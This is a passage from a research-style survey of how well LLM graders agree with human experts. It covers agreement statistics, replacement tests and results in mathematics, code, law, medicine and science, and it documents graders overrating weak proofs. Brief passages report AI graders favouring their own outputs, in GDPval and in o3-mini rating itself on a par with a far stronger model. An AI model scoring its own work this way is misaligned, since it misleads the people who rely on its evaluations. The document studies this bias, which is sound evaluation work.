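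QWK also depends on how much the quality of the work varies. If we drop the outputs that the expert scored 1 or 5, the remaining 75 have a QWK of 0.50, although the grader's MAE on them is 0.61, not much worse than the 0.55 for the full set. The expert scores vary less in this subset, so the gap expected by chance is smaller and errors of the same size lower QWK more. The same grader therefore gets a higher QWK on a sample with many excellent and many worthless items than on a sample of middling work.

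When most outputs get the same grade, QWK can be close to zero even if nearly all the scores match. For example, experts might give 95 of 100 outputs a 5 and the other five a 4. The grader also gives five 4s, but to different outputs, and gives the rest a 5. Exact agreement is then 90%, within-one agreement is 100%, and QWK is −0.05. The grader's scores are always close to the experts', but they are useless for finding the weaker outputs.

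### Bias at each grade and at the pass mark

The grader's overall bias is +0.35 points, but the bias varies when calculated separately for each expert score.

| Expert score | Outputs | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 25 | +0.76 |
| 3 | 30 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.27 |

The grader scores weak and middling outputs too high, good ones correctly on average, and the best ones slightly too low. Subtracting 0.35 from every score would remove the overall bias but make the scores of the best outputs less accurate.

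Even a grader with purely random errors would look generous at the bottom of the scale and severe at the top, because it can only match or exceed an expert score of 1 and can only match or fall short of a 5. Random errors in the expert scores have a similar effect, because an output that received a 1 by mistake deserved a higher score. The bias at score 3 is better evidence of generosity, since the grader had equal room to err in both directions. Of the outputs the expert scored 3, the grader scored 16 higher and only 2 lower.

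Each row also contains few outputs, so the bias in a single row is less certain than the overall bias. The overall bias is clearly positive, with a standard error of about 0.07. At expert score 1, which has only 10 outputs, the standard error is 0.22, and the true bias could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly a full point.

If 4 is the pass mark, the expert passes 35 outputs and the grader passes 52. The grader passes 20 outputs that the expert would reject and rejects 3 that the expert would pass. More than a third of the outputs it passes are therefore below the expert's standard, even though 94% of its scores are within one point of the expert's. The largest source of these wrong passes is outputs that the expert scored 3 and the grader scored 4. In MAE and QWK, each of these is a one-point error, the same as a 5 scored as a 4, because both measures weight all steps of the scale equally.

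Cohen's kappa corrects agreement on the pass-or-fail decision for chance. The grader and the expert make the same decision on 77% of the outputs. Given their pass rates, they would agree on 49.4% by chance (0.35 × 0.52 + 0.65 × 0.48). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.77 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) = 0.55.

### Testing whether a grader could replace an expert

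When there are two experts, treating the grader as a third marker gives a fair comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the grader could replace one of the experts when there are three or more.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each item, it compares the left-out expert's score and the grader's score with the remaining experts' scores, and whichever is closer wins the item. On a numerical scale, distance is the root mean square of the gaps between a score and each of the remaining experts' scores. Suppose three experts give a proof 2, 3 and 3, and the grader gives it 4. If the expert who gave the 2 is left out, the remaining scores are both 3, so the 2 and the 4 are equally far away and the item is a tie. If an expert who gave a 3 is left out, the remaining scores are 2 and 3. The left-out expert's distance is 0.71 and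 the grader's is 1.58, so the expert wins.

Over all the items, let G be the share on which the grader is at least as close as the left-out expert, and H the share on which that expert is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both. The grader beats the expert if a significance test supports

G > H − ε

where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the grader being cheaper and faster. The paper recommends an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. It uses a paired t-test, or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test if there are fewer than 30 items, and corrects for testing against several people at once. The share of experts that the grader beats is its winning rate, and the grader passes if this is at least 0.5. The paper advises using at least three experts and 50 to 100 items.

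A grader can pass without being as good as an expert. With ε at 0.2 and no ties, a grader that is closer than the expert on only 41% of the items satisfies the inequality, and would pass given enough items. The choice of ε can determine the result. In the paper's experiments with four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05.

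Ties are a problem when most items have the same grade. SummEval's consistency ratings are nearly all 5s, so a program that always gave a 5 would pass. Mistral-7B, a small model, did pass on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, although its correlation with the experts over all the SummEval ratings was only 0.12. The paper corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its grade's frequency, so that the rare low grades count as much as the 5s.

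Nagl and colleagues applied the test to 45 solutions to their law cases. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI systems wrote the other 15. Five reviewers, mostly at the level of skilled annotators, shared the grading. Each solution received scores from three of them, who didn't know who or what had written it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, with ε at 0.15 and errors measured on the 100-point scale.

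| Measure | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Winning rate | 0.60 (pass) | 0.00 (fail) |
| Average share of items on which the judge is at least as close | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Pearson correlation with the reviewers' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MAE | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Bias | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The person who wrote each exam case also graded the solutions to it. Nagl and colleagues used these scores for a second version of the test, which checks whether the judge or a reviewer comes closer to a single expert's scores. The judge again passed the test on solutions written by people, with a winning rate of 0.60, and again failed it on those written by AI systems, with a rate of 0.00.

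The bias is close to zero in both columns, so reporting only the bias would have hidden the difference. But the winning rate of zero overstates the failure, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the solutions by AI systems. The judge clearly lost to one reviewer, against whom it was at least as close on just 1 of 11 solutions. Against another it was at least as close on 6 of 9, but nine solutions were too few to establish a win. The pass is also uncertain, since with five reviewers the winning rate can only change in steps of 0.20, and Nagl and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.95 for the 0.60.

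Results from the other judges make the contrast more convincing. Of the six models tested as judges, two passed when grading solutions written by people, and none passed when grading solutions written by AI systems. Someone who plans to grade model outputs should therefore validate the grader on model outputs.

### When different experts score different items

The alternative annotator test compares the grader with individual experts, so each expert has to score a reasonable number of items alongside the others. Large projects often spread the work over many people who each score only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. This version needs at least three human scores per item, but it does not matter who gave them.

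The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human scores for each. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that works for more than two raters. It then replaces one of the three scores with the grader's and calculates alpha again. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may drop by 0.04 to 0.56. The grader passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

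Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, though choosing the method on the same items favours the models. Results depended heavily on the task. All 11 models tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on a dataset about persuasion. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only around 100.

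One dataset had known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, the test becomes too easy when people barely agree. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

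### What to report

A report on a grader should include the confusion matrix. For a five-point scale, the matrix has only 25 numbers, and readers can use them to calculate the basic measures of agreement, including the error rates at any pass mark they choose. The report should also state how many items were graded, how they were selected, and who gave the expert scores.

An evaluation of a grader should report exact agreement, within-one agreement and MAE alongside the same measures for the best constant guess and for one expert compared with another. The comparison with the constant guess shows how much the grader adds beyond knowing the usual grade. The evaluation should also report bias, both overall and at each expert score, and the share of work that the experts and the grader would each pass. If people produced some of the work and AI systems produced the rest, it should report results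 separately for each group. For a replacement test, it should also state the value of ε, the number of experts and the number of items each expert scored.

Papers should give the formula for any chance-corrected coefficient they report, because the name alone can mislead. For example, Mahdavi and colleagues also report Gwet's AC2, which is meant to handle unevenly distributed grades better than QWK. The formula they print is not Gwet's, so their values may not be comparable with AC2 values from other studies.

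## Agreement rates found in different technical fields

LLM graders match the reference verdict on almost 99% of short mathematical answers, but they match fewer than half of the reference scores for code quality. Much of this difference comes from the number of possible scores on the scale and how obviously good or bad the work is.

### Mathematics

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a Google DeepMind grader that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score olympiad-style proofs. Its prompt contains the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The grader rates each proof as correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) or incorrect (0), while the human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

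The researchers compared the grader with the experts on 840 proofs, one from each of 14 public models for each of 60 problems. The grader most often confused "incorrect" and "partial" proofs. These errors usually change a proof's score by about a point and rarely decide whether it passes. They are also to be expected in this sample because it contains many weak proofs. On the 30 harder problems, the experts gave 13 of the 14 models less than 40% of the available points.

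For their main result, Luong and colleagues compared the grader's average score for each model with the experts' average. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal systems that DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

Correlations this high are compatible with many wrong scores for individual proofs. Suppose the systems' true average scores have standard deviation s, and the grader's score for a single proof has a random error with standard deviation e. Averaging over n proofs shrinks the error to e/√n, so the correlation between the true averages and the grader's averages is

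r = s / √(s² + e²/n)

According to the experts' scores, s is about 1.2 points for the 14 public models on the 30 harder problems. If e were 2.5 points, a very large error on a scale from 0 to 7, r would still be 0.93, the same as the observed correlation. But if its errors followed a bell curve, that grader would miss the true score by more than one point on about 69% of the proofs. The real errors may well have been smaller, because favouring some systems over others also lowers the correlation. The formula may also explain the lower correlation for the internal systems. If their scores were closer together, with s at 0.8, the same grader would reach only 0.87.

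Scores for individual proofs are much less accurate. Luong and colleagues also published IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs with expert grades, sorted into the same four categories in roughly equal numbers. Five models graded these proofs without a reference solution or guidelines. OpenAI's o3 chose the right category most often, for 54.0% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for guessing. A version of Gemini Deep Think had the smallest mean absolute error, at 18.4% of the scale or about 1.3 points, but chose the right category for only 50.2% of the proofs.

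Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with ProofAutoGrader's high correlations to averaging and to the reference solution and guidelines that ProofAutoGrader receives. A later experiment suggests that averaging matters more. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ProofAutoGrader with reference solutions and guidelines on all of IMO-GradingBench. It chose the right category for 56.1% of the proofs, compared with 67% on a smaller test set. The researchers then had an AI system rewrite the grader over 200 iterations, which raised its accuracy on the full set to 60.1% but reduced its mean absolute error only from 17.8% to 17.5% of the scale.

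An accuracy of 56% on four grades is not obviously worse than human performance. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, had several people grade answers to 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. In 144 pairwise comparisons, the graders agreed exactly 56.2% of the time and within one point 89.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. On IMO-GradingBench, where the four categories are about equally common, an accuracy of 56.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. However, experts would probably agree more often on olympiad proofs than on research mathematics, because olympiad problems have known solutions and leave less room for disagreement. On proofs with planted errors, Ospanov and colleagues similarly found that most leading models usually came within a point of the expert grade, but exact agreement was low.

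Even average scores can be inaccurate for particular systems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports high consistency between automatic scores and blind expert scores for two full runs of its own proof-writing system, but notes that the two kinds of score diverged for several systems in Luong and colleagues' results. A benchmark that relies on an automatic grader can therefore rank most systems correctly and still misplace one.

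### Software

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the clearest figures for code quality, based on 54 code directories, most with ten to fifty source files. Each directory has an overall score and scores for four qualities, including readability and robustness, all from 1 to 5. The grader, a commercial model released in 2026, matched the reference score exactly for 25 of the 54 directories (46.3%), with a mean absolute error of 0.67. Because the sample is small, the true rate of exact agreement could be from about 33% to 60%.

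Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, settling their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, and used it to score the other 39. For most of the directories, the study therefore measures how well one language model agrees with another, as Wahi acknowledges. This could raise the agreement rate if the two models both overrate tidy code, or lower it if the model-made reference scores contain errors.

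With a later version of its prompt, the grader matched the reference for 12 of the 15 engineer-scored directories (80%) but only 28 of all 54 (51.9%), which means it matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, since the prompt had been tuned on the same 15. But the other 39 also have a different kind of reference, and the two possible causes can't be separated using these figures. The study doesn't report how often engineers agree with each other, so it is also unclear how much better than 46.3% a second engineer would do.

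Short commands are easier to grade than whole directories. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 answers from second-year computing students. Each question asked for a command and was worth 0.25 to 1.25 points. The instructors each graded every answer independently, using a rubric that lists accepted solutions and the deduction for each common mistake.

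With the rubric in its prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro came closest to the instructors. Its QWK with their consensus was 0.886, compared with 0.948 between the instructors themselves. The gap is more apparent in points. The instructors' scores differed by 0.028 points on average, while Gemini's differed from their consensus by 0.100, more than three times as much. The coefficients are high partly because the instructors gave about three quarters of the answers either full marks or zero.

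Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that agreement declines consistently as questions demand more reasoning, but their figures show a weaker pattern. The table gives the intraclass correlation between model and instructor scores at each of the four difficulty levels, averaged over the four models.

| Level of question | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Displaying information | 0.87 | 0.83 |
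| 2. Creating, copying or moving files | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3. Permissions, searches and simple pipelines | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4. Advanced system management | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With the rubric, agreement is slightly higher at level 1 and about the same at the other three levels. Without the rubric, agreement is the same for the hardest questions as for the easiest, and lowest for the file operations of level 2. On this evidence, an instructor would gain little by reserving human marking for the hardest questions.

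### Professional work

*GDPval* covers the widest range of occupations, from nursing to industrial engineering, but its agreement rates come from comparisons rather than scores. Experts in each occupation compared a person's work with a model's on the same task, then chose one or declared a tie. OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to do the same. The agreement measure gives one point if the grader and expert make the same choice, half a point if only one of them declares a tie, and zero if they choose different pieces of work. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and the experts and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

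Because ties earn half points, a program that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's 65.7% is only about 16 points above that and the experts' 70.8% about 21, so the gap between them is more serious than the raw percentages suggest. The grader also agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's strongest models, which OpenAI connects with evidence that models favour their own answers. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not handle them, for example when they required internet access.

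In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of AI-generated research directions, five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. The grader, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%). With only ten pairs, the likely range for the grader's rate is 54% to 80%, so its lead could be due to chance.

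In law, expert ratings can be a weak standard for judging an LLM grader because the experts disagree with each other. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 115 questions in German university tax law exams. Each reference solution consists of separate legal statements worth a set number of points, and an LLM grader decides how much credit an answer earns for each statement. Three people with a background in tax law scored the answers on 20 of these statements. All three gave the same score on only three of the 20, and their intraclass correlation was 0.367.

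On 59 statements, the LLM grader's scores nevertheless had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with the average human score. This coefficient is the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.718 would mean the same order for about 86% of pairs. That is surprisingly high given the intraclass correlation of 0.367. With agreement that low, the average of three people's scores is so noisy that even a perfect grader would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.8 with it, and Kendall's tau is usually lower than Pearson's coefficient. The 59 statements were probably easier to score consistently than the 20, or the intraclass correlation estimated from the 20 is too low. Either way, the grader seems to order answers sensibly, but these data don't show how many points its scores are off by.

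Long research reports are also hard to grade because an expert may have to check dozens of requirements. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided the task into 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. Nine annotators and three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the same 303 reports by three commercial research systems. People with a strong scientific or technical background wrote the criteria, working on topics they knew. The paper calls them experts, but they were not specialists in the subject of each question.

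The study uses macro F1 to measure agreement between the grader and the human. For each possible verdict, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of criteria given that verdict by both grader and human, FP the number given it only by the grader, and FN the number given it only by the human. Macro F1 is the average over the verdicts, so common and rare verdicts count equally. When the only verdicts were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76. With a third verdict, "partially satisfied", it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

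### Medicine

Medicine has the most data on how often experts disagree. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores a model's answers in medical conversations against written criteria. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and physicians have independently judged part of the data.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 with the physicians' agreement among themselves, which ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme. The paper argues that GPT-4.1's result mostly reflects disagreement between physicians, who split on about 22.5% of cases. This disagreement probably explains only part of the gap between GPT-4.1's score and a perfect one. When two physicians split, a grader still matches one of them, so with two physicians per case it could match about 89% of their verdicts. The physicians' own macro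 F1 is a better comparison for GPT-4.1's score than a theoretical maximum.

In grading, a recent open model agreed with physicians at least as closely as they agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 judgements from HealthBench, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. Gemma's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for a physician against the others. The difference is small but larger than the sampling error.

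Two graders can agree with physicians at similar rates and still score the same model differently. *MeditronFO* also compared the benchmark scores that Gemma and GPT-4.1 gave to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. On the subset of criteria that physicians had agreed were important, Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1's. On the full benchmark, gpt-oss-120b scored higher with Gemma as the grader, even at the model's lowest reasoning effort, than it had at its highest with GPT-4.1. A developer who switches graders therefore cannot compare new scores with old ones, and no single correction fixes the difference.

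*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, measures how disagreement over single criteria affects the score of a whole answer. Two physicians judged 911 criteria with identical wording and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.512. Their resulting scores for 78 cases differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. On 52 English cases that overlap with HealthBench, model graders agreed with physicians at an F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians agreed with each other at 0.728. Whether the graders do better or worse than physicians therefore depends on the cases, and 52 cases are too few to settle the question.

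Whether a grader counts as good enough also depends on the rule for accepting it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has three chief physicians judge 159 answers independently and compares its grader with their majority verdict. It accepts the grader if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' own macro F1 values, or if the grader's 95% confidence interval includes their average. With fewer items, the interval widens and the second condition becomes easier to meet, so a small study could accept a poor grader.

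### Scientific work

Some of the closest agreement with experts on a graded scale comes from grading proposed scientific laws. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the grader matched the experts' combined score exactly on two thirds of the items, and its QWK with that score was 0.84. QWKs between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. A proposed law has a definite structure that a grader can compare with the correct one, so scoring it depends less on taste than scoring most scientific writing does.

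Plans for experiments are more open-ended. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had two experts rate 60 records of AI agents planning experiments. For the quality of the agents' predictions, the LLM grader had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with one expert and 0.72 with the other, while the experts had 0.65 with each other. Averaging the scores for each model that produced the plans raised the grader's correlations to 0.86 and 0.92 and the experts' to 0.94. Averaging therefore makes agreement between human experts look stronger too, as it did for ProofAutoGrader. The benchmark applies its threshold for strong agreement, a correlation of 0.70, to the averages. On single records, the grader's correlation of 0.59 with one expert would have fallen below it.

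Agreement on research ideas is lower, even between people. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields on six qualities. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, with correlations down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. The experts agreed least on soundness, which was also the only quality on which Astra agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. All 72 ideas came from systems running on Astra, so the study does not show how the model would judge ideas from other sources.

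Novelty is even harder for language models to grade. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) compared six systems' grades for 277 ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5, with reviewers' grades. Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.18, about what random guessing would produce if the five grades were equally common. No system gave a 5, and two strong models gave a 3 in 48 of 60 ratings of ideas that reviewers had graded 1 or 2. To test whether the models lacked information, the researchers added a closely related earlier paper that the submission had not cited, but only 3 of 40 ratings changed.

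In *LabCompiler* (2026), eight biologists audited a sample of LLM scores for laboratory protocols. Depending on the task, the average expert score was between 1.6 percentage points below and 1.8 points above the average LLM score. This rules out a large overall bias, but not large errors on individual protocols.

### The figures side by side

The table collects the results for single items. It leaves out correlations between averages.

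| Source | Work and scale | Items | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Short mathematical answers, right or wrong | 800 | Exact agreement | 98.9% | Not reported |
| Luong and colleagues | Olympiad proofs without reference, four grades | 1,000 | Exact agreement | 54.0% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same proofs with reference, four grades | 1,000 | Exact agreement | 56.1% | Not reported |
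| Wahi | Code quality, 1 to 5 | 54 | Exact agreement | 46.3% (mostly model-made references) | Not reported |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Structure of scientific laws, five grades | 135 | QWK | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Linux commands, up to 1.25 points | 1,200 | QWK | 0.886 | 0.948 |
| *MeditronFO* | Medical criteria, met or not met | 29,511 | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
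| Sharma and colleagues | Report criteria, satisfied or not | 303 reports | Macro F1 | 0.72–0.76 | Not reported |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Experiment plans | 60 | Spearman correlation | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | 72 | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The safest comparison is between the last two columns of the same row. For Linux commands and scientific laws, even this slightly favours the grader, because the studies compare its scores with the experts' combined score. Comparing rows makes sense only if they use the same measure and, for exact agreement, a similar number of possible grades.

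Several other results do not belong in the table. *GDPval* and *The Alien Space of Science* measure choices between two pieces of work. The tax-law study uses one coefficient for the grader and a different one for the experts, and calculates them on different numbers of statements. *LabCompiler* compares only averages. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) mainly reports whether grader and expert agree that a proof passes, which does not count grading errors that leave both scores on the same side of the pass mark. *GDPval* includes some engineering design tasks, but none of these studies gives a separate agreement rate for engineering design.

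### What goes with high agreement

The form of the work predicts agreement better than its subject does. DeepMind built its graders for short answers and for proofs on the same model, but the short-answer grader has the correct answer in its prompt and only has to decide whether the final answer it is grading is equivalent. For instance, it may have to decide whether "all real numbers except −4" describes the same set as an expression in interval notation. Out of 800 answers, it accepted one wrong answer and rejected eight correct ones. A proof grader has to follow an argument that may differ from the reference solution at every step. In physics, too, model scores agreed well with expert ratings on structured questions but not at all on essays.

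Explicit criteria also help. In the Linux study, adding the rubric to the prompt cut the MAE of all four models by 25% to 31%. Grades for novelty, which has no comparable list of accepted answers and deductions, were close to useless. But a detailed scheme is not enough to ensure agreement. Three people rarely agreed on the scores for the tax-law statements, even though each statement had a point value and a reference text. Wind and colleagues found partly satisfied statements especially subjective, which suggests that criteria need to specify what earns partial credit as well as full marks.

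Scales with fewer grades produce higher agreement rates, but not always because the grader is more accurate. In the study of scientific laws, exact agreement was 89% on the memorisation label, 92% on the validity label and 66.7% on the five-level score. After correction for chance, the five-level score had the highest agreement, with a QWK of 0.84, compared with kappas of 0.77 and 0.82 for the two labels. Chance also explains some of the fall in *ResearchRubrics* from two verdicts to three, since random guessing yields a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. The rest is a real drop in agreement, probably because it is hard to decide what "partially satisfied" means.

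Agreement is high when the work is plainly good or bad. In *GDPval*, both the grader and the experts agreed most often on work by the weaker models, which was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, more of their work becomes hard even for experts to judge. An agreement rate measured on older models' work is therefore likely to be too high for newer models' work, even if the grader has not changed.

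## Where on the scale graders give too much credit

LLM graders give most of their excess credit to weak and unfinished work, a pattern that average bias doesn't show. They usually recognise complete and correct proofs, but they often give several points to proofs that experts consider worthless.

### Finding the bias at each score

The grader's bias at each expert score is the average of its score minus the expert's, over all items the expert gave that score. For the invented grader in the section on measuring agreement, this bias ranged from +0.76 at an expert score of 2 to −0.27 at 5.

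The overall bias is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of items at each score, so it changes with the work. Suppose the expert gives one system's outputs 40% 1s, 40% 2s and 20% 3s, and another's 20% 3s, 40% 4s and 40% 5s. The same grader has a bias of +0.60 on the first system and −0.01 on the second, so its averages are 2.4 and 4.2, compared with the expert's 1.8 and 4.2. The gap between the two systems is a quarter smaller in the grader's scores than in the expert's, although the grader applied the same standard to both.

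Breaking bias down by topic is also useful. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares three models with instructors on 3,041 answers from a university software course. The models' scores correlated almost equally well with the instructors' (0.79 to 0.82), but their biases were −0.55 for DeepSeek, +0.06 for Gemini and +1.28 for Qwen. DeepSeek was severe on average, but it marked questions on software architecture more severely (−1.16) and questions on Spring Boot, a Java framework, leniently (+0.32).

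### What happens to weak proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues show the pattern most clearly, using two sets of proofs. The first contains one solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro to each of 90 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists for 2017 to 2023. Human evaluators marked the place and type of every error, then graded each solution from 1 to 4. A 1 means the solution has nothing useful beyond obvious facts, a 2 that it has some non-trivial facts but no coherent proof, a 3 that it is missing one non-trivial part, and a 4 that it is correct. The second set contains 385 MathArena solutions by 12 models to problems from the 2025 international and USA olympiads. If a solution had a grade of 0, the researchers kept it with a probability of only 0.14.

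Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded both sets with a single prompt and no reference solution. The model had to analyse each proof step by step, find all the errors and choose a grade from 0 ("no progress") to 7 ("perfect"). It gave too much credit to proofs that people had graded 0 to 4. It almost never gave less than 3, so a proof worth 0 typically gained three points or more. No cut-off on its scores reliably separated proofs with no progress from those with some, but it was good at distinguishing proofs worth 6 or 7 from the rest.

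The grader's overall bias on the MathArena proofs is about two points, as calculated from other figures in the paper. The root mean square error is 2.745, and its square, 7.53, is the average squared gap between the grader's scores and the human grades. This average equals the two variances plus the squared bias, minus twice the covariance. By the covariance formula for QWK, a value of 0.359 means that the two variances plus the squared bias add up to 7.53 / (1 − 0.359), or 11.75. The human grades have a variance of 5.86, and the correlation of 0.665 implies a variance of 1.72 for the grader's scores, which leaves 4.2 for the squared bias.

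| | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Overall bias (calculated) | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Standard deviation of human grades | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation of grader's scores (calculated) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Scores more than two points off | 51% | 31% |

Randomly discarding proofs graded 0 does not change the expected bias at any grade, including 0, but it lowers the overall bias. The overall bias would have been even higher on the full set of MathArena proofs.

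ProofBench, the dataset from Ma and colleagues, allows a comparison of more graders. It contains 435 proofs, one by each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Experts with olympiad or equivalent experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts differed by more than a point, they had to agree first on whether the proof was worthless (0), partial (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or correct (7), and then on the score. The experts could also consult a judgment written by a model. If these judgments pulled their scores towards the models', the graders' errors are larger than they appear in this dataset.

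Six models graded the proofs with only the problem and general instructions. All six were too generous, with an overall bias ranging from +0.92 for o3 to +2.61 for GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues also had o3 grade with the experts' reference solution and marking scheme, which brought its overall bias to almost exactly zero. Without this material, o3 overrated bad proofs and slightly underrated good ones. Its scores were 1.7 points higher without the material than with it on proofs rated 0 to 2, and 0.8 points lower on proofs rated 5 to 7. The gap had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the proof.

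In a further test, two small models attempted 36 of the problems. Experts gave about 70% of these proofs a 0, and the average expert score was about 0.85. Without reference material, GPT-4o's mean absolute error on these proofs was 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 on the main dataset. Because scores can't go below 0, under-credit accounts for at most 0.85 points of that 3.9, and excess credit accounts for the remaining three or more.

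Reference material did not always stop older models from giving too much credit. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts scored solutions by 11 models to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad. Three models then graded the same solutions with a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct grading. The experts gave the 11 models an average of 4.6 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 18.7. The experts also scored some models much higher than others, giving an average of 12.6 points to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.9 to o3-mini. As a grader, o3-mini rated the two about equally, giving DeepSeek-R1 18.4 and itself 19.5.

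Similar errors occur outside mathematics. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how well passages answered search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The models scored 45% to 67% of the passages above the human rating and only 5% to 12% below it. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score but often gave it a 1 or a 2. Their stated probabilities did not help identify these mistakes. Qwen's average probability for its score was about 0.98 when it wrongly accepted a passage, the same as when it was right. The task is much simpler than grading a proof, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these rates are not reliable estimates for current graders of technical work.

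Newer graders still tend to be too generous on average. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, experts gave an average score of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, averaged 0.830, and the most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 0.901. These differences are larger than they look, because no grader could have exceeded the experts' average by more than 0.205, and Llama 4 Maverick exceeded it by about half that amount.

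### Why partial credit is hard

A grader needs to find only one serious gap to reject a proof as incomplete, but it also has to judge how far the argument is from working to decide whether the proof deserves 1 point or 4. That requires knowing how a working argument would continue.

For example, one ProofBench marking scheme covers a problem from the 2025 USA olympiad that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials must both lack the same term, two for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive terms, and two for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct. A solution that stops after the second step earns at most 3 points. One that only works through examples and quotes relevant theorems earns nothing, even if every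 statement is true.

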